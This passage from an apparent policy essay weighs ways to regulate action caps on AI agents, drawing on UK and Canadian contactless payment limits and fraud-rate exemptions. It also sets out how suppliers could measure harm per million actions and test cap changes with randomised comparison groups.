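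A flat premium would make matters worse. The customer would pay the same whichever cap it chose and would no longer bear the loss, so the looser cap would always look better. Insurers of a new kind of agent may also have too few claims to know what to charge.

### Limits that bind every competitor

A rule that applies to everyone removes the advantage of having the loosest cap. Under the US market access rule, for example, no broker can win business by dropping its checks on orders. A regulator could go further and set a maximum cap, while letting suppliers choose a tighter one.

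A single maximum high enough for coding agents would barely restrict many others. The maximum can also become the usual setting, as £100 did for most UK banks. Regulating actions with a known danger, such as refunds or deletions, would make more sense than setting one number for everything an agent does.

Suppliers could agree on a common limit themselves. Canada has no legal limit on contactless payments, but its industry keeps to C$250 (about £135). But an industry limit depends on companies continuing to cooperate, and at least one respondent told the FCA that coordination could hold back competition and innovation.

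Letting users choose their own caps would protect few of them. Most major UK banks let customers lower their own contactless limit, but fewer than 1% of those who can change it do. The default therefore matters more than the range of settings. A regulator could require suppliers to start every customer on a tight cap and record who raised it.

UK rules already let a bank skip the extra identity check on larger online purchases only while its fraud rate stays below a reference level. If the rate goes above that level, the bank has to notify the FCA and stop using the exemption until it has brought fraud back down.

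The same approach could work for agents. A supplier could set its own caps while its rate of harm stayed low, and would have to return to a fixed maximum if the rate rose. This would reward suppliers whose agents had improved, but it would also give every supplier a reason to undercount harm, so somebody independent would have to check the figures. New suppliers would have trouble qualifying because they have so few sessions. Several respondents raised a similar concern about small firms when the FCA considered a reference rate for contactless payments.

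### Measuring what a looser cap costs

To find out whether they are loosening caps that were too tight or just conceding to customers, suppliers would need to record harmful actions per million actions before and after each change. Counting per session would be misleading, because a looser cap allows longer sessions.

The worked example has just under one runaway per million actions. At that rate, a cap of 176 allows about 170 harmful actions per million, and a cap of 1,438 allows about 1,420. If a supplier raises its cap from 176 to 1,438 and its agents are no more reliable, the rate of harm should rise about eightfold. If the rate stays level, the agents have improved enough to make up for the looser cap.

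Smaller changes take much more data to detect. Suppose a supplier says runaways have halved, from two per million actions to one. To have an 80% chance of confirming this at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 23 million actions from before the improvement and as many from after. The example company would take more than seven months to collect each set, while a supplier with 100 customers of that size could do so in less than a week.

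Suppliers often upgrade the model or add a check around the time they change a cap, so comparing results before and after the change is unreliable. A supplier could instead raise the cap for a random half of its customers and compare harm, false trips and completed work between the two halves. The UK had no such comparison group when it raised the contactless payment limit nationwide in 2021, so nobody knows how much fraud there would have been if the limit had stayed at £45.
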